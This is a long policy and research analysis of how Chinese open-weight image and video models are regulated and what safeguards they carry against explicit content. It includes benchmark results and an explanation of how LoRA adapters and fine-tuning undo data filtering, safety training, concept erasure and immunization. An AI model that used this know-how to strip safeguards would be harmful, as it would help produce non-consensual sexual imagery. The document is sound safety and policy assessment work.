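The assessment covers one provider's model and service at one point in time. If the provider also publishes the weights, people who download them do not get the hosted service's filters and account controls. An unaltered copy should still behave roughly as the model did in the raw-output test, so the test has some relevance to open release.

The 2025 standard has rules for models that run on a customer's own device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, include a module that reviews outputs and keeps safety logs, and send updated keyword lists when the device goes online. This could work for a phone maker that controls the software around the model, but not for model weights released on their own, which people can run without the module.

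Adapters are a more serious problem because they change the behaviour that the test measured. The company must reassess its service after its own major updates, but nobody has to reassess a base model when someone else publishes an adapter for it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen family, best known for its language models, had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. Most may be harmless, but no test before launch could have covered them because they did not exist yet. The assessment applies again only if somebody offers a derivative as a service to the mainland public, and it then depends on that person coming forward to file.

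### New rules for publishers since 2025

An export rule from October 2026 comes closest to a legal duty on people who publish model weights. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries, proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. While the ministries consider the proposal, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it transfers a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

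The proposal favours open release. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said companies open-sourcing AI technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as they reported the export. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same account said the restrictions would not cover foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface.

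The procedure gives the government a record of who is exporting what, but it does not include a content test. A company must report the parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and its expected value. The spokesperson justified the AI controls by citing malicious code and attacks on critical infrastructure, and did not mention sexual content.

Other official documents place no duties on publishers or encourage them. In *上海市加强开源体系建设实施方案* (2025), Shanghai's government set a target of more than three million open-source developers by 2027 and promised computing resources to open-source platforms. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, found that plans for graded controls on open weights had not led to legislation by August 2026. They also point out that the best-known draft AI law, written by scholars at the Chinese Academy of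 Social Sciences, has no official status.

Courts could still hold a publisher liable after harm occurs if a victim proves fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* reports that, according to the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's September guidelines, developers and providers both owe a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026). A victim might argue that a developer was at fault for publishing an image model without filtering its training data, but the guidelines do not settle whether that argument would succeed.

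Some companies have gone further than the law. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for hosted use and open release of a model, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as a risk-management framework for future releases. Unlike the Measures, the policy distinguishes between hosting and publishing a model, but it is voluntary and addresses systemic risks from very capable models, not pornography.

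### Should publishers have to pass a test?

Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, wants lighter rules for open models. According to China Policy's summary, he argues that regulators should not copy rules written for closed products, because open development has its own controls, with many people inspecting the model, finding its flaws and sharing safety research. He would divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users according to risk. Alibaba publishes both Qwen and Wan, so it has an obvious interest in lighter rules.

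The argument is weaker for sexual images than for software flaws. People who find a security hole in a model they rely on usually want the developer to fix it. On an image hub, many of those studying a model want it to produce explicit pictures and share adapters for that purpose, so community effort can weaken a restriction as easily as strengthen it.

Even supporters of open models have doubts about safety. In *Open-Source AI*, Jia, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,136 people recruited largely through ModelScope, a group likely to favour openness. About 61% thought that openness helped safety at least sometimes, the lowest figure among the six benefits listed. Better control of safety risks was the most common reason for choosing a closed model, at 43%.

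The government has strategic reasons to want developers to keep releasing open models. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models for free and domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware to them. Government offices, banks and the military can also run an open model offline, without depending on a supplier that might cut them off. China Policy says that filing and evaluation duties burden small firms most, though open models were supposed to help them.

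Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that officials also feel little threat at home. Internet users in China must verify their identities, platforms monitor what they post, and the most capable language models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. His argument is about political dissent and applies only partly to sexual images. Platform monitoring can catch someone who distributes explicit pictures in China, but it doesn't stop private generation or protect victims abroad. Hardware costs offer little protection either, because hobbyists run image models on home computers.

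Critics of light regulation point out that nobody can recall published weights. Cheung and Wang report that Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this worry at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. At the same event, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would file ordinary open models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep models relevant to national security closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

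Webster replies that a ban is only one option. Developers can keep dangerous information out of the training data or train the model to refuse, and officials may decide that this is enough. He also notes that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by roughly six months, which gives Beijing time to spot a new danger and block a release. His reply is weaker for sexual images, because people have already misused publicly available models to make them.

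None of these proposals is aimed at pornography. An ordinary image model would probably fall into Chen's lowest level, but its publisher would still have to file it, which the Measures do not clearly require today. The effect of filing would depend on the test. Under the existing standard, a model that never refused an explicit request could pass, and an adapter could change the model after the test.

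A duty limited to publishers of image and video models would be easier to defend. It could require them to remove explicit images from the training data and report a separate score for how the bare weights respond to explicit requests. Developers that already file a hosted version have to filter their data and test raw outputs anyway, so the extra cost would be small for them, though not for a startup or university that only publishes models. People could still turn to older or foreign models. The best reason to try it is that people built so little explicit content on Stable Diffusion version 2.

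## Checking what restrictions an open model from a Chinese developer carries

Chinese law does not clearly require a company to test a model before publishing its weights, so an assessor has to find out separately what restrictions each open model carries. Most of the evidence is in three documents. The technical report describes how the company built the model, the model card is the web page that accompanies the download, and the licence sets out what users may do. Six questions are worth answering for each model:

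- Did the developer remove explicit images from the training data, and how?
- Did it train the model to refuse sexual requests?
- Does a filter come with the weights?
- What does the licence forbid, and what can the developer do about a breach?
- What does the company's own hosted version block?
- Has anyone measured how often the unmodified model produces explicit images?

The documents are most useful for the first question. For the last two, an assessor needs test results.

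### What developers disclose about training

The table covers four image models and two video models. It draws on technical reports, including *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, *Z-Image* (2025), *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), and on the Qwen-Image model card (2025) by Qwen, Alibaba's model team.

| Model | Release | Explicit images in training data | Safety training or bundled filter |
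|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Filter for sexual, violent and offensive images | Later training aims at image quality; no safety checker among the files |
| Z-Image (Alibaba) | Open weights | AI model scores each image for explicit content | No section of the report on either |
| Wan 2.1 (Alibaba) | Open weights | Internal AI model scores all images and videos | Later training aims at picture and motion quality |
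| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | Open weights, Tencent's own licence | Not stated | Not stated |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | Open weights, Tencent's own licence | Filters described for watermarks, borders and logos | People annotate the final training set |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (Alibaba) | Hosted only at launch | Filter for inappropriate images | Later training rewards image quality and following instructions |

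Alibaba reports filtering sexual material from the training data for all of its models in the table. For Qwen-Image, it did this at the first stage of data preparation, before training began. For Z-Image, it trained a model that reads both pictures and text to tag each image with details such as the number of people in it and to score the image for explicit content. Alibaba's technical report on Wan describes a similar score from an internal safety model. This filtering, together with checks for blur, excessive text and other defects, removed about half of Wan's original data collection.

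Alibaba describes these filters without giving the cut-off score or the error rate. A strict cut-off would remove classical nudes and some swimwear along with pornography, while a lenient one might leave plenty of nudity for the model to learn from. Outsiders can't check the result either, because the European Open Source AI Index found no explicit description of Wan2.2's data sources.

Tencent started with more than 10 billion images for HunyuanImage 3.0 and kept less than 45% of them. Its report lists filters for watermarks, logos, collages, borders, AI-generated pictures and poor image quality, but does not mention sexual content. Tencent may still have removed explicit pictures, and the 2025 standard requires it to check the data for them if it offers the model as a filed service to the mainland public. But an assessor can't assume that Tencent filtered them out, because the report doesn't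 say so.

The wording of such reports can also mislead. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes removing "sensitive information", but its examples are watermarks, borders and logos. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes reducing more than 10 million hours of video to about 800 million clips by removing material such as collages, static scenes and unattractive footage.

Safety training is harder to find than data filtering. After the main training, Qwen-Image's developers fine-tuned the model on clear, detailed and photorealistic pictures. Human annotators then chose the best and worst of several images made from the same prompt. Tencent used similar methods to make HunyuanImage 3.0 more realistic and reduce distorted bodies and objects. Alibaba rewarded Qwen-Image-2.0 for attractive pictures, good portraits, consistency and following instructions. This kind of training probably makes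 a model more likely to draw whatever the user asks for, including sexual content, unless the developer also rewards refusals.

Filtering out pornography also addresses only part of the problem of fake nudes. A sexual image of a real person needs a recognisable face as well as a convincing body, and developers are working hard to improve faces. Alibaba added celebrity images to Qwen-Image's training data to improve its portraits. In September 2025 it published the weights of Wan2.2-Animate, which can replace a character in a video and copy movements and expressions, according to Alibaba's release notes for Wan2.2. These abilities have many legitimate uses in film and advertising, but they also mean that a model trained on no pornography could supply the face for an abusive image if someone else trained it to produce sexual content.

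A bundled filter is the easiest restriction to check for, because it would normally appear among the downloaded files. The five folders in Qwen's Hugging Face download of Qwen-Image hold the image network and the parts that process text and convert data into pictures, but no safety checker. The sample code on the model card also saves the generated picture without checking it.

### How much a filter can miss

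Large image collections can still contain a lot of sexual material after filtering. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs whose creators had applied an explicit-content filter. About 130 million pairs still came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as unsuitable for work. A second filter, which checks how well each picture matches its caption, left about 33 million of those pairs.

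These are estimates based on the type of website, so some of the pictures may be harmless. The 130 million pictures are about 1% of the collection, so on this count alone the collection would pass the software check in China's 2025 standard.

The same paper notes that researchers found thousands of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, and that LAION-5B's own classifier had failed to flag some of them. It concludes that neural-network filters cannot guarantee the removal of all such material, or of all non-consensual intimate imagery, and that updating the filters is not enough. For ordinary pornography, where the aim is to make the model bad at drawing it, a developer could fairly respond that no filter is perfect and that a model may learn little from rare examples. That response is much weaker for abuse images, because keeping even one is unacceptable whether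 or not the model learns from it.

*HiDream-I1* (2025), the report on an open image model from another Chinese developer, is more specific than most because it names the classifier that flagged images for removal. LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, has made the classifier publicly available, so outsiders can test it on their own pictures and see what it misses. The developer may not have used the same version that missed images in LAION-5B.

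### How unmodified models perform in tests

The best way to judge a filter is to ask the finished model for explicit pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with eight open image models in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. They assembled 6,432 prompts in 14 risk categories, two of which cover explicit and borderline pornography. They generated two images per prompt, and an AI model with 3 billion parameters judged whether each image contained the risky element that human annotators had described. A prompt counted as a success if the judge flagged at least one image.

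| Model | Explicit prompts that succeeded | Borderline prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6% | 92.3% |
| Janus Pro (DeepSeek) | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| FLUX | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4% | 88.3% |
| HiDream | 78.1% | 88.4% |
| CogView4 (Tsinghua University group) | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| SDXL | 70.7% | 66.3% |
| PixArt-alpha | 20.8% | 59.5% |

Janus Pro, HiDream and CogView4, all from Chinese developers, score in the same range as the Stable Diffusion models and FLUX, which are Western. On this evidence, Chinese open models are neither unusually permissive nor unusually strict.

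The HiDream entry appears to be HiDream-I1, the model whose developer removed flagged images from the training data. This filtering did not stop the model from drawing explicit scenes, and it produced a flagged picture for 78.1% of the explicit prompts. The classifier may have missed enough explicit pictures for the model to learn from, or the model may have combined what it learned from paintings, underwear advertisements and other permitted images.

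PixArt-alpha shows that a much lower rate is possible. It succeeded on 92.8% of the prompts about weapons and conflict, so something about its development made it much worse at generating pornography in particular. Zhang and colleagues think that developers tend to reduce pornographic risks first and neglect others.

The percentages need some care. Counting a prompt as a success if either image is explicit gives a higher figure than counting individual images. If the two images were independent, HiDream's 78.1% would correspond to about 53% of images:

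1 − √(1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.53

Some prompts work more reliably than others, so the true share of images probably lies between 53% and 78%.

The judge also makes mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues put its average accuracy at 91.8%. If it wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless images, a model that never drew anything explicit would still score about 16%, because each prompt gives the judge two chances to err. PixArt-alpha's true rate could therefore be much lower than 20.8%.

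The choice of prompts also raises the scores. Zhang and colleagues tried their prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded those that failed to produce the intended content. The remaining prompts are useful for comparing models, but the scores overstate how often an arbitrary sexual request would succeed. The selection may also make Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX look worse than the other models.

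The benchmark did not include Qwen-Image, Z-Image, Wan or Tencent's Hunyuan models. Their scores can't be inferred from those of the tested models, because PixArt-alpha and Janus Pro differ by more than 75 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be riskier across the 14 categories, probably because they follow instructions better. This is a reason to test the newer models before trusting their filters, but the pattern is loose for explicit content, where the oldest Stable Diffusion model tested had the highest score of all.

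### Permissive and restrictive licences

Alibaba released both Qwen-Image and Wan2.2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which sets no rules on what people make. Someone who uses Qwen-Image for pornography may be breaking the law but is not breaching the licence, so Alibaba has no contractual claim over the downloaded copy. It could still report a crime to the police, or close the person's account if they also use its hosted service.

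By contrast, the licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) includes an acceptable-use policy with 20 prohibitions, none of which mentions pornography, nudity or sexual content. The policy dates from November 2024, almost a year before the model came out. It reads like a general policy for many kinds of AI, with bans on military use and on practising medicine without a licence.

Several of the general clauses still cover sexual misuse. Users must not break any applicable law, exploit or harm minors, harass or defame people, or impersonate someone without consent. A person in mainland China who sold obscene pictures made with the model would breach the clause on applicable law. A fake nude of a colleague would probably breach the rules on harming and harassing others, and perhaps the rule on impersonation. It is much less clear whether explicit pictures of invented adults breach the policy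 in a country where they are legal. Tencent could cite a clause against violating the "social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions", but it is so vague that users can hardly know what it rules out.

The policy also forbids users from bypassing Tencent's safeguards, but that rule only helps if the model has safeguards, and the technical report does not describe any.

The HunyuanImage 3.0 licence does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it treats any use of the model or its output there as unauthorised. Tencent (2024) excluded the same places in its licence for HunyuanVideo. A user in Britain who makes a fake nude with HunyuanImage 3.0 is therefore in breach just by using the model. This simplifies Tencent's legal position, but it doesn't stop anyone in Britain from downloading a copy.

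If a user breaches any term, Tencent can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. To enforce the licence, Tencent would first have to identify the user. The courts of Hong Kong have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

Tencent has a better chance of enforcing its licence against people who publish modified versions. The licence's restrictions also cover those versions, and anyone who distributes one must include the restrictions in their own terms and tell the next user about them. Tencent could check this by reading pages on model hubs, without seeing any generated images. If an uploader had left out the restrictions or advertised a prohibited use, Tencent could end their licence and ask the hub to remove the file. Alibaba has no such grounds for acting over Qwen-Image, because Apache 2.0 lets people distribute modified versions for any purpose. Tencent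 could still have difficulty enforcing its terms, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

Neither Tencent's licence nor its technical report records a case of the company enforcing these terms. An assessor should ask Tencent how many licences it has ended and how many removal requests it has sent to hubs, because without either, the acceptable-use policy is little more than a warning.

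### Comparing the download with the hosted service

The Qwen-Image model card links to Qwen Chat, Alibaba's hosted service, but does not state what the service blocks. Tencent's report and licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 do not describe the hosted version's filters either. A hosted service should be stricter than the downloadable model because of the provider's legal duties, but testing is the only way to measure the difference.

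The test should send the same requests to both versions and record, for each request, whether the service refused it, whether the service generated a picture but withheld it, and whether an explicit picture reached the user. With the downloaded model, only the last result is likely to vary. The difference between the two versions' rates of explicit pictures measures the release gap.

In a hypothetical test, an assessor sends 200 explicit requests to each version. The downloaded model produces explicit pictures for 150 (75%) and the hosted service for 10 (5%), so the release gap is 70 percentage points. With 200 requests, chance could move the first figure by about six points in either direction and the second by about three, so a gap this large would be convincing, but a gap of five points would not. A company that runs both versions could produce real figures in a few days.

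A model can have several hosted versions, and their filters may differ. Alibaba, for instance, offers online demonstrations of Z-Image on both ModelScope and Hugging Face. An assessor has to test each service separately and record the country they accessed it from, because the Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

The hosted version may also be a newer model than the one available for download, in which case a comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from the differences between the models. A company can solve this by testing the older model on its own servers, with and without the filter. Outsiders usually can't run that test, and the problem has grown as Alibaba has stopped publishing the weights of its best models.

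### Newer models that companies have kept closed

On 6 August 2026 Alibaba opened a public test of Wan3.0, which can generate 30 seconds of video at a time and closely reproduce a character from reference material. According to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026), people can use it through Alibaba's websites and apps, and the company has announced developer prices of 0.3 to 1.2 yuan per second. At the top price, a 30-second clip costs 36 yuan (about $5).

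Atlas Cloud (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, checked Alibaba's official pages on Hugging Face and GitHub two weeks later and found no open version of Wan newer than 2.2. By its count, Alibaba has kept four successive flagship versions closed: 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0.

Alibaba has moved in the same direction with Qwen-Image. The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides with near-perfect text accuracy* reports that version 2.0 launched as an invitation-only test on Alibaba's cloud service and a free demonstration in Qwen Chat. Most users expected the weights to follow, because Alibaba had released them for the first version. The abstract of the May 2026 technical report does not announce a release of weights, while the abstract for Z-Image does.

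The newsletter AI Central traces the change to September 2025, when Alibaba launched the language model Qwen3-Max without open weights. The company has promised to keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes", which suggests that smaller models will remain open but does not explain why the larger ones are closed. The announcement of Wan3.0 gives no reason for withholding the weights either, so the decision is not evidence that Alibaba was worried about pornography.

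The first release of Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 could make pictures from text but could not edit an uploaded picture, which an undressing tool needs to do. Tencent said it was still training the model for such tasks and would release the ability soon, so the delay had nothing to do with safety.

Keeping new models closed does not remove access to those already published. Wan2.2 remains available, and The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Wan2.2, its improved open-source video generation model* reports that its smallest version can make high-definition video on a single consumer graphics card. Very large models are also becoming easier to run at home. Tencent has compressed HunyuanImage 3.0 from 80 billion parameters to 20 billion, which is small enough to run on one high-end gaming card.

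### Open release and built-in safeguards

Developers justify open release mainly by its benefits to others. Alibaba wants Wan to expand the creative possibilities of video production and give universities a model they could not afford to build. It also hopes to narrow the gap between open and commercial models. Its Z-Image team criticises closed models as "black boxes" whose results others cannot reproduce, and presents its small model as an affordable alternative. The team estimates that the full training run cost about $628,000, far less than for many leading models. Tencent also argues that closed systems limit transparency, and says it wants the community to explore new ideas with HunyuanImage 3.0.

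The test by Zhang and colleagues shows that these benefits are real. It depended on open weights, which let researchers run all eight models under the same conditions, without a company's filter. Nobody outside Alibaba can test Wan3.0 this way.

Alibaba and Tencent describe the design of their models in detail, down to the filters for blur and picture borders, but they disclose much less about how they handled sexual content. For example, a researcher can download the weights of Qwen-Image but can't find out how many explicit pictures its filter missed.

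Critics want safeguards built into the model because the other restrictions depend on the user's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current image models still pose significant safety risks. *Who's in and who's out?* shows why automatically filtering the training data is not enough alone. Developers could also have people check samples, add a second classifier and test the finished model before release. This would cost money and might make the model worse at drawing ordinary bodies, which matters to artists and medical illustrators.

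The critics have the better argument here, because safeguards do not conflict with developers' stated reasons for openness. A university can study a model just as easily if it draws pornography badly. PixArt-alpha is some evidence that a developer can publish a capable model with a low rate of explicit output. It is harder to answer the objection that users may restore what the developer removed, in which case the safeguards would only delay misuse.

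Publishing test results avoids most of this dispute. A developer could state on the model card what its filter removed, how often the filter was wrong and how often the finished model produced explicit pictures in a standard test. This would not make the model worse for artists or researchers, and assessors could compare models without relying on a single sentence in a technical report.

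## Why adapters remove a model's restrictions and which safeguards still work

Requiring developers to build safeguards into a model makes most sense if users can't easily undo them. The way LoRA adapters work makes them cheap to produce and hard for a developer's restrictions to stop.

### How LoRA works

An image model is made up largely of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights called a matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in that grid. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping the original matrix *W* fixed and learning a correction to it:

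W′ = W + BA

*B* is a tall, thin matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and their product is the same size as *W*. The rank is the width of *B*, which equals the height of *A*. A lower rank means fewer new numbers to learn.

For a layer of 3,072 by 3,072 and a rank of 16, the count is:

- *W* has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 parameters, which stay the same.
- *B* has 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 new parameters.
- *A* has 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 new parameters.

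The adapter therefore adds 98,304 parameters for this layer, about 1% of the original number.

At the start of training *B* contains only zeros, so the correction is zero and the model behaves as before. Training then changes *A* and *B* until the model's output resembles the new examples. A low-rank correction can't represent every possible change to *W*, but Hu and colleagues suspected that a model that has already learned a great deal needs only a simple change to adapt. Their experiments on language models supported this. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288. Similarly, an image model that already draws faces, skin and fabric probably has fairly little left to learn before it can draw explicit scenes.

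Keeping *W* fixed saves memory as well as storage, because the computer needs extra working data only for the parameters it is training. For GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with 35 terabytes as complete models. Image models are much smaller, and Hawkins and colleagues report that making an adapter that imitates a real person takes less than an hour on a consumer-grade computer, with a small set of pictures.

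The same saving makes adapters easy to share. Alibaba's Qwen-Image has about 20 billion parameters in 60 blocks of layers, according to *RT-Lynx* (2026). An adapter that changed four layers of the size above in each block would have about 23.6 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter would take up 47 megabytes and the base model 40 gigabytes. Someone who has downloaded the base model once can collect dozens of adapters and switch between them in moments.

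An adapter, however, works only with the base model it was trained for or a close relative, so a developer that publishes a good base model makes many adapters possible. Users can also add *BA* to *W* permanently. The altered model then runs as fast as the original, and a hub that receives it gets one complete model, with no separate adapter to inspect.

### Why the four restrictions are weak

Even if a developer removes explicit pictures from the training data, the maker of an adapter can supply new ones. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) used a harmless substitute to test the filtering of children's images and concluded that this filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

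This is compatible with the history of Stable Diffusion version 2, on which people built very little explicit content after Stability AI filtered the data. Creţu and colleagues tested whether someone could put back what a filter had removed. The hub counts show how many people bothered to do so when they could stay with version 1. Filtering can push hobbyists towards another model without stopping anyone determined to use the filtered one. If every good model had the same filter, more people would presumably make the effort.

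Safety training is weak for a different reason. It can leave an ability in place and teach the model not to use it. The best evidence comes from language models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning can break a model's refusals. Restoring them took only 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. This quick recovery suggests that refusals depend partly on a shallow mechanism near the model's output, which a small adapter could plausibly disturb without changing much else. The published reports on the main Chinese image models describe little safety training of this kind, so an adapter may have few refusals to overwrite.

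People who run the model at home can leave out a separate filter, so an adapter doesn't have to bypass it. A licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it can't prevent misuse. Hawkins and colleagues found models apparently intended for sexual images of real people on hubs whose terms forbid them.

### What altered models add in a test

Wang and colleagues compared the harmfulness of images from 170 altered models and 18 base models. To choose the altered models, they divided harmful uses into 17 types and sampled up to 11 models of each type. Every model received the same 34 prompts, two for each type. Only ten prompts concerned sex or nudity; the rest covered subjects such as violence, drugs and copyrighted characters. An AI model scored each image for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 100 images.

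| Models | Prompts counted | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 18 base models | All 34 | 3.07 |
| 170 derivatives | All 34 | 3.12 to 3.16 |
| 170 derivatives | Those matching each derivative's advertised purpose | 3.42 to 3.49 |

The higher figure in each range is for prompts that included the activation words recommended by the derivative's maker.

Wang and colleagues compare the base models' average score of 3.07 with the derivatives' scores of 3.42 and 3.49 and conclude that the derivatives are specialised for harmful content. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the base models' average covers all 34 prompts rather than only the target prompts. When both groups are scored on all the prompts, the difference is less than 0.1. The target prompts may also have been more provocative than the rest, in which case the base models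 would have scored higher on them too. A fair comparison would use each base model's score on the target prompts alone.

The base models' high score is the more important result. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so these models already drew much of what the harmful prompts requested before anyone altered them. If they had carried strong restrictions, their average would have been close to 1 and the derivatives would have scored much higher than they did. Adapter makers therefore probably had little to remove from many of these models.

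This doesn't show that the base models drew pornography readily. A model can draw violence well and nudity badly, as PixArt-alpha did in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and an average over 17 types of harm would hide the difference. Hubs also treat some hobbyists' versions of SDXL as base models, so the 18 may include some that were already fine-tuned.

If base models are already so compliant, the main attraction of an adapter may be that it reliably produces a particular person, pose or drawing style, which a general model may manage only now and then. The test scores fit this explanation. Across all 34 prompts, adding the activation words raised the derivatives' average score for image quality from 3.83 to 4.00 but lowered their score for matching the prompt from 2.91 to 2.66, apparently because the words pulled each picture towards the derivative's speciality. An explicit adapter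 is therefore good evidence that somebody wanted a certain kind of picture, but weaker evidence that the base model would not produce it.

### Removing a concept from the weights

A developer can try to make an existing model unlearn a concept, known as concept erasure, instead of retraining it from scratch. *VisualErase* (2026) explains that early methods either retrain selected weights or suppress the model's response to words for the unwanted concept. Most methods redirect prompts that name the concept so that the model produces something else.

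Redirection acts on words, so the ability to draw the concept may survive elsewhere in the model. *VisualErase* cites research that recovered erased concepts without text. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on a few examples can also bring a concept back. Many unlearning methods for language models also seem to hide knowledge without deleting it, according to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026).

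*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on seemingly unrelated pictures could accidentally restore concepts that developers had removed. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 removal and safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by fine-tuning each protected model on harmless pictures and then giving it harmful prompts. It scored robustness from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that the protection held up better.

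The scores ranged from 0.149 to 0.980 when the researchers retrained all the weights on general pictures. LoRA training did the least damage for most methods, with six of the 11 scoring above 0.9, but two scored below 0.15. The exact values are hard to interpret because the published formula gives 0.5 for a model whose safety did not change, so the scores are more useful for ranking the methods.

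The language of the captions used in retraining also affected the results. One widely used method scored 0.684 after retraining on general data but averaged 0.291 after retraining with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi. The researchers did not test Chinese captions, which would be sensible to include when assessing models from Chinese developers.

These failures are easy to miss because the pictures often look as good as before, or better, and match ordinary prompts just as well. A company that adapts a protected model for a customer, for example to draw in a certain style, could weaken the protection without noticing. Alam and colleagues therefore want developers to test safety again after routine changes. Retesting would help a careful company, but the good LoRA scores are little evidence of what happens when someone deliberately trains an adapter on explicit pictures.

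Newer removal methods resist attacks better. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that reversed leading removal methods and a new method that resisted it better. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) compares several methods and reports that those designed to withstand attacks are generally the most robust, but do significantly more damage to related content that the model should still be able to draw. If the removed concept is nudity, this content could include swimwear, medical illustration and classical sculpture. A developer that sells to artists and advertisers therefore has a commercial reason to choose a weaker method.

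### Making a model resist fine-tuning

Because removed concepts are so easy to restore, some researchers also try to protect the model against later training. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024), an early attempt, reports that models hardened against hostile prompts could still relearn a removed concept through fine-tuning. Later papers often call this protection "immunization". The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights so that this training fails or progresses very slowly, while training for harmless purposes still works.

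The newest evidence on image models is discouraging. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunization methods, three of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the "harmful" ability was imitating an artist's style. They trained protected and unprotected copies identically and compared how closely their images resembled the artist's work. A score of 20 means the protected copy's resemblance was 20% lower than the unprotected copy's, and a negative score means the protected copy learned the style better.

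When the attacker behaved as the developer had expected, the two methods that protect against one style at a time scored between about 18 and 40. This is only a partial defence, since the protected model still achieved most of the resemblance. When the attacker behaved differently, the scores fell for every artist. A third method, which protects against several styles at once, averaged 20.8 under the expected conditions and −5.3 after one simple change to them. Preparing the model for a wider range of attacks did not solve the problem.

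These scores are for protecting an artist's style, not for blocking sexual content, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model, so they can't be used to predict how long protection against nudity would last on Qwen-Image or Wan. But the reason for the failure probably applies to those models too. The developer has to guess how people will train the model, and once the weights are public, people can train it however they like.

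Research on language models also suggests that protection depends on the attacker's effort. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a new defence against harmful LoRA training at two intensities. After the gentler training, the model with the new defence complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, compared with 1.3% for a model with ordinary safety training. After the stronger training, the figures were 61.0% and 67.5%. The low rates in the first test were mostly due to the weak attack, so that test alone would overstate the model's safety.

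Creţu and colleagues propose that altering a protected open model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Alibaba estimates that fully training Z-Image cost $628,000, and no defence described here comes close to imposing that cost on someone with a home computer. Resistance to fine-tuning may still be worth having if it discourages casual users, but developers should state which kinds of training they tested and how much effort each attack took.

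### Safeguards that a host can run

A company that hosts a model controls the filter even when someone else made the derivative. This matters because, of the harmful derivatives Wang and colleagues collected, two commercial services offered 3,930 through programming interfaces, so customers could use them without downloading anything. Hawkins and colleagues note that output filters often make it harder to create non-consensual images with closed models.

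Wang and colleagues tested five safeguards on six derivatives with the same 34 harmful prompts, making 204 attempts per safeguard. The standard safety checker examines the finished picture, while the other four can make the result less harmful. Without any safeguard, the average harmfulness score was 3.38.

| Safeguard | Attempts flagged | Average harmfulness with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety checker | 16.67% | Not measured |
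| SAFREE | 87.75% | 2.94 |
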